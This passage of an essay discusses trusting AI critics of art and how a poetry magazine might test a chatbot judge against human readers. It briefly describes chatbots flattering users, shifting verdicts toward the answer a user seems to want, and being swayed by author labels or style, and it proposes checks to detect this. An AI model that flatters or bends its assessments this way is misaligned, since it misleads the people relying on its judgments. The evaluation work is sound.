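A novel published last week is a harder case. A calibrated model might give an 80% chance that most critics will praise it, and a reader can reasonably believe that, but calibration doesn't show whether those critics are good judges. Under Fileva's argument, she could defer to the model if she knew it was the better judge. But Miss Beevor knew that Fechter was a famous teacher of the skill he was judging, while the reader may know only that the model is good at predicting reviews.

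The chatbot could fill part of this gap by giving reasons that she can check against the novel. Suppose it says that the narrator is lying about the night of the fire, and that a train ticket in chapter three reveals the lie. Pessimists don't object to testimony about what a book contains, and she can look for the ticket in chapter three. If it isn't there, she should stop trusting the verdict. If it is, she has evidence that the chatbot has identified a real feature of the novel, and she can begin to see for herself whether the trick is clever. Hopkins's rule would then allow her an opinion about that part of the novel, but not yet about the whole.

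*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), which isn't about art, recommends that users treat an AI as a fallible authority and weigh its word with their other evidence. They should withdraw their trust if they see signs of systematic bias, if the question lies outside the AI's competence, or if an equally reliable authority disagrees. This is good advice for a school board choosing novels, since its decision affects other people and it can easily consult teachers and critics too.

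The paper also suggests telling the AI about considerations it may have missed and asking it to reassess. This is risky with art, since a chatbot may change its verdict in response to a good reason or to signs of which answer the user wants. The board would learn more by asking again in a new conversation, including the overlooked fact but not the board's opinion.

Often the reader doesn't need to decide whether the novel is great before she has read it. Until then, she can say that critics admire it or that it sounds worth reading.

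### Revising your own poem

A poet can take advice more freely than Nguyen's marathon comparison might suggest. Nguyen points out that artists regularly rely on other people's judgment, as when an actor follows a director's instructions without seeing how the scene will work. The poet is making something for readers, so she isn't cheating if she takes a shortcut. Nguyen adds that some artists, perhaps including Miles Davis, want to find their own way, and a poet like that might refuse help for the same reason a runner refuses a taxi.

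Even a poet who welcomes help can't do much with a verdict alone. If a chatbot predicts an 80% chance that readers will find the third stanza weak, she doesn't know whether to cut it, rewrite one line or move it to the end. If the chatbot is well calibrated, she knows how seriously to take the warning, but she still doesn't know what is wrong or whether those readers are the ones she is writing for.

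Suppose instead that the chatbot says line nine has an unnatural word order, used only to put "moon" at the end for the rhyme. She can see at once whether the word order is unusual. Then she can read the line aloud, try a plainer version and decide which she prefers. The chatbot has pointed something out so that she can perceive it herself, as good critics often do.

Used this way, the chatbot needs much less authority, because the poet makes the judgment herself. It doesn't have to feel anything, and its stated reason doesn't have to be what produced its verdict. If it is wrong about the line, she has lost a minute. She may also agree that the word order is strange but keep it because the speaker of the poem is drunk.

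She could still be deferring without knowing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robson thinks people are bad at telling where their aesthetic judgments come from and rely on testimony more than they realize. After reading that a line is clumsy, the poet may hear clumsiness that she would never have noticed, or that isn't there. She can guard against this by putting the poem away for a few weeks, or by showing both versions to a friend without saying which is the revision.

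The stakes are higher if she asks whether she is good enough to give up her job and write full time. She can't settle that by rereading one line, and a chatbot that praises most drafts could mislead her as Miss Beevor misled her pupil. She should ask several people who know poetry well and have no reason to please her.

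## How should an AI critic be tested?

Suppose the editors of a poetry magazine receive 10,000 poems a year and want a chatbot to choose which ones they should read. They can test the chatbot by comparing its verdicts with people's, but they need to choose the right people first, because statistics can't correct for asking the wrong ones.

### Whom to ask, and what to ask them

The editors should first write down their standard and their reference population. They might want the poems that subscribers would prefer or the ones that most of the editors would accept, and a chatbot could predict one well and the other badly.

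Summary results can hide disagreement between groups. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared groups of people who had judged the same answers from six chatbots. The groups disagreed substantially about individual answers but ranked the chatbots identically. With ten chatbots, the same amount of disagreement would have changed the ranking 86% of the time. A magazine has to choose individual poems, so it needs to know about disagreements over each one. If subscribers' and editors' judgments both matter, the magazine should test the chatbot against each group's judgments separately.

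People and the chatbot must also answer the same question, with the same information and options. Kirstain and colleagues, for example, compared PickScore with friends who knew less than the users whose choices they had to predict. If readers can answer "both poems are bad", the chatbot should have that option too.

### Which poems to use

New or unpublished poems make the best test, because the chatbot can't have learned their reputations. When Moëll asked DeepSeek R1 to sort passages by type, it recognized an Orwell essay and put it in the top literary category instead of with journalism, even though its reasoning included the line "Nobel-level might be excessive for this excerpt alone". The magazine's latest submissions would avoid this problem, as long as the editors keep them offline and out of later models' training data.

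The editors should remove names, cover letters and lists of prizes before anyone judges the poems. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) took similar precautions in *LitReview Arena*, where experts compared reviews of scientific literature written by people and by AI. They hid who or what had written each draft, randomized which one appeared on the left, and gave experts only topics they knew.

### How many verdicts to collect

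Several people should judge each pair of poems. If a share p of the reference population prefers poem B, an estimate of p from m independent verdicts has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/m), which follows from a result that Li and colleagues prove. When p is 0.8, the standard error is about 18 percentage points with five verdicts and 9 with twenty, so five readers are too few to distinguish an 80% preference from a 60% one.

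The editors should keep the pairs that readers disagree about. Ma and colleagues left such pairs out when they trained HPSv3, which is a defensible way to get clean training data, but a test needs them to show whether the chatbot can identify when people disagree.

Some readers should judge the same pair twice, a few weeks apart. If 80% of verdicts favor poem B, two different readers will disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%, of the time. If every reader has a settled preference, nobody will change their answer the second time. If instead each reader is unsure and has an 80% chance of picking B each time, readers will contradict themselves 32% of the time. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that the gap between how often readers disagree with each other and how often they contradict themselves measures lasting differences between people. A large gap means the magazine's readers have different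 tastes, and a small one means they find the choice hard.

Finally, the editors should report calibration and resolution as well as accuracy, because accuracy doesn't show whether they can trust the chatbot's "80%" or whether it can tell clear preferences from close ones. Measuring these takes more poems, because if the editors sort 100 pairs into ten bins by stated probability, each bin has only about ten. With one verdict per pair, luck alone would typically move the observed frequency in a bin near 50% by 16 points.

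### The limit that disagreement sets

Even a perfect chatbot can't match every reader when readers disagree. If it picks poem B, it matches a randomly chosen reader with probability p, and if it picks A, with probability 1 − p. The best it can do is the larger of the two:

best possible match = max(p, 1 − p)

Two randomly chosen readers agree if both pick B or both pick A:

agreement between two readers = p² + (1 − p)²

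| Share preferring the more popular poem | Best possible match with one reader | Agreement between two readers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 52% |
| 70% | 70% | 58% |
| 80% | 80% | 68% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% |

Suppose that in every pair of poems, 80% of readers prefer the same one. Two readers chosen at random will then agree 68% of the time, and a chatbot can match individual readers at most 80% of the time, by always picking the more popular poem. A chatbot that matches them 75% of the time agrees with readers more often than they agree with one another. To do that, it has to pick the more popular poem in about 92% of pairs.

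A chatbot can beat people on this test without having better taste than they do. It can score well by predicting the majority's choice, while a reader loses points whenever she prefers the less popular poem.

For a whole test, the limit is the average of max(p, 1 − p) over all pairs, but estimates from a small panel tend to be too high. In *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of AI-made graphic designs, five designers judged each pair, and on average 74.1% of the panel voted with its majority. If they had all chosen by coin toss, the average would still have been about 69%, because the closest possible split among five people is three to two. The true limit for predicting one designer's choice is therefore probably below 74%.

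*TASTE* also warns that an accuracy above 78% on its data probably means that test answers leaked into training or that the labels are flawed. The warning is sensible, but 78% is not a strict limit, because models tested on that data predict the panel's majority, which is easier than predicting one designer's choice. If 80% of all designers prefer a design, the majority of a five-person panel will favor it about 94% of the time.

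*TASTE* also recommends reporting accuracy separately for pairs with different levels of agreement. Divided pairs reveal little about who predicts well. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that experts and non-experts may be indistinguishable when the labels are very uncertain. If readers split 60 to 40, a perfect predictor scores 60% on average and random guessing scores 50%. With 100 verdicts, the standard error is about five points.

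### Could the chatbot replace one of the judges?

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the comparison with individual people into a formal test. They leave out one human judge at a time and check whether the model or that judge better matches the rest. The model gets an allowance for being cheaper than a human judge, and it passes if it wins against at least half of the judges. The test needs at least three judges and 50 to 100 items.

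Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, adapted this for cases where different people judge different items. Their test replaces one of three human verdicts on each item with the model's, and the model passes if disagreement rises by no more than 10%. About 100 items were often enough. Even with each model's best prompt, only 95 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed, and the result depended mainly on the task.

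Passing the test means little if people hardly agree with each other. In simulations, a model that answered at random sometimes passed when human agreement was below 0.1, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. On one set of preferences between AI-generated images, agreement was only 0.12.

A model can also pass the test by following the majority and ignoring a smaller group with different taste. Omar and colleagues therefore offer a stricter version, in which a model also fails if it makes the panel's judgments more uniform than people's are. A magazine that wants to publish a range of poetry should use that version.

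### Checks for false success

A chatbot can match readers for bad reasons, such as preferring longer poems when readers happened to do the same. The editors can look for this by changing one thing at a time:

- They should show each pair in both orders. If the chatbot scores single poems against a list of criteria, they should shuffle the list too. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order of the possible scores, and of the criteria, affects AI judges.
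- They should add a famous name, an unknown name and an AI label to the same poem. They could also tell the chatbot that it wrote the poem itself, since *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that such labels can bias verdicts in either direction.
- They should have the user claim to have written the poem, to love it, or to hate it, and check whether the verdict changes as well as the tone.
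- They should match the poems' lengths, or at least make sure that readers preferred the shorter poem in half of the pairs. A chatbot that always picks the longer one will then score 50% overall and zero on that half.
- They should include deliberately difficult, harsh or ugly poems and report the results for them separately. If one pair in ten turns on such a poem, a chatbot could misjudge all of them and still score 90% against a panel's majority verdicts.

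Researchers can also test whether an AI critic is misled by surface style. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) rewrote pairs of answers so that the worse one had the more attractive style. The editors could do the same with poems, for instance by giving the weaker poem in a pair a neater rhyme scheme, but they would need readers to confirm that it was still weaker.

For each check, testers should count how many verdicts changed and measure the average change in score. If a famous name raises half the scores by a point and lowers the other half by a point, the average change is zero even though every score changed.

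Stable verdicts can still be wrong. For example, a chatbot that gave every poem a 7 would pass all the checks for stability. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small models score 300 answers three times each. The models gave the same score all three times for 97% and 92% of the answers, but their scores correlated with people's average ratings at only 0.28 and 0.34.

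### Why agreement among models is weak evidence

Asking a second chatbot instead of more people might save the editors money, but Zhao and colleagues' study of literature reviews shows why this is risky. The study compared experts' verdicts with those of two models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2.

| What the judges compared | Qwen and experts | Two experts | Two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the literature | 59% | 83% | 78% |
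| Support for claims | 55% | 56% | 75% |
| Structure | 60% | 64% | 75% |
| Suggestions for research | 62% | 56% | 74% |
| Overall usefulness | 61% | 86% | 75% |

The two models agreed with each other about 75% of the time. If each matched the experts 60% of the time and their errors were unrelated, they would have agreed only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), so they probably shared preferences that the experts didn't have. One may have been a preference for AI writing, since the experts ranked the human drafts first for overall usefulness, ahead of those from nine AI systems, while Qwen ranked them eighth.

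Some of the gap comes from the scoring. Experts could call a pair a tie or say both drafts were bad, but Qwen had to pick a winner. It automatically got half credit on pairs where the experts didn't pick one, which pulls its score toward 50%. The scoring can't explain why Qwen ranked the human drafts so low. Showing Qwen relevant examples of expert judgments and writing raised the correlation between its overall ranking and the experts' from 0.47 to 0.79. Zhao and colleagues warn that using such examples could also reinforce whatever is fashionable among experts.

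Using more or better models doesn't necessarily help, because their errors can overlap. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested AI judges on a benchmark of general chatbot answers. Ten judges built from small models had such correlated errors that their votes were worth only about 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were worth about 1.4 independent ones. Judges from different companies shared errors about as much as three Gemini models did. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even two different kinds of automated judge tend to make mistakes in the same cases.

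*SAGE* (2026) reports agreement above 94% among an AI system's own ratings of literary works, but states that nobody has tested whether this holds for other model families. This agreement shows that the system's ratings are stable, but we would need to compare them with readers' or critics' verdicts to know whether they are good.

### Correcting an imperfect judge

Suppose the chatbot approves 40% of the magazine's 10,000 submissions, and the editors want to know what share a majority of them would accept. They read a random sample of 200 poems and find that the chatbot approves 90% of the poems they would accept (its sensitivity) and rejects 70% of those they wouldn't (its specificity). Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction:

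true share = (approved share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here it gives (0.40 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1), or about 17%. The uncorrected figure was more than twice as high because the chatbot approved many poems the editors would reject.

The correction removes the bias but doesn't save the editors any work here. Sensitivity and specificity are estimates from 200 poems, so the corrected figure has a margin of error of about ten points. If the editors ignored the chatbot and counted the poems they accepted in the sample, they would also get 17%, with a margin of only about five points. Lee and colleagues show that their method beats human labels alone only for some combinations of accuracy and true share.

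Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, study a method that uses the labeled sample to estimate the chatbot's average error, subtracts it, and gives the chatbot's verdicts less weight when they are less informative. With the best weighting, this does at least as well as the human labels alone. But even with unlimited free verdicts from the chatbot, it can multiply the value of the human labels by at most

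1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the chatbot's verdicts and people's. In the magazine's case ρ is about 0.46, so 200 labels are worth at most about 253. At a correlation of 0.9, they would be worth about 1,050.

Dorner and colleagues also prove that the gain can't exceed a factor of two if the judge is no more accurate than the model it is evaluating. For example, suppose a new model's stories win 80% of comparisons judged by people, and an AI judge matches those people's verdicts no more than 80% of the time. The developer would still need at least half as many human verdicts as without the AI judge. In experiments on general chatbot tasks, the gain was usually less than a factor of two, and exceeded it only when strong models judged much weaker ones.

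A chatbot can agree with editors most of the time without saving them any work. If editors reject 95% of poems, a chatbot that rejects every poem agrees with them 95% of the time but doesn't help them find the poems they would accept.

These methods correct totals but don't correct verdicts on particular poems. The magazine's chatbot would approve 4,000 poems, and the editors would accept about 1,500 of them. It would also reject about 167 poems that the editors would have accepted. Saving the editors from reading 6,000 poems may be worth that loss if the 167 are a random selection. If they are mostly difficult poems, the magazine will gradually stop publishing such poems.

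### Can a model predict what will last?

Researchers could also test the chatbot on forecasts. It would read a new novel and state the probability that the book will make a major prize shortlist within two years, still be in print in twenty, or be widely admired by critics in fifty. The researchers would score the forecasts once the outcomes were known. This is a slow version of Hume's test of time, and it lets them check calibration against events instead of a panel's opinions.

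Predicting a book's success works as a test only for new books, because a model's training data already covers the reputation of older ones such as *Middlemarch*. Researchers could get results sooner by training a model only on texts from before 1850 and testing it on later novels, though the model would have much less to learn from.

The nearest evidence comes from science and isn't encouraging. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) describes a study by Huang in which GPT-4o-mini rated papers from a machine learning conference for their potential to disrupt the field. It rated a paper that later became one of the most cited above one that didn't only about 42% of the time, when guessing would get 50%. But GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, it saw only titles and abstracts, and disruption isn't the same as citations.

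Forecasts about art would have other problems. Prizes depend on who sits on the jury and which books publishers enter. Reprints depend on sales, copyright and school reading lists, and critical standing depends partly on the author's connections. A model could therefore do well by recognizing a famous author's style. To measure what it learned from the book itself, researchers should compare its forecasts with a simple one based on the author's fame, the publisher and advance sales.

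The forecasts also need to stay secret, because if publishers promote the novels a model favors, the promotion may make its predictions come true. And as with Hume's test, a book that is forgotten may still have been good.

### What the tests can't decide

If the chatbot passes every test against the editors' verdicts but fails against the subscribers', the magazine knows whose taste the chatbot predicts but still has to decide whose taste to follow. Collecting more verdicts would make both results more precise but wouldn't help the magazine decide.

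The problem is more serious for someone who thinks that one poem can be better than another regardless of what people prefer. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) distinguishes a model's agreement with human labels from its agreement with the right answer, which nobody observes. If only 20% of critics recognize the better of two poems, a chatbot that picks the better poem will agree with a randomly chosen critic 20% of the time, while one that picks the worse poem will agree 80% of the time.

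Tests can still inform the choice by revealing how the human judges behave. They might show that subscribers often contradict themselves, that editors favor famous names, or that both groups change their minds after a third reading. Hume would count these as reasons to trust a group less. But changes of mind after a third reading would not matter to a magazine that aims only to please people on a first reading.
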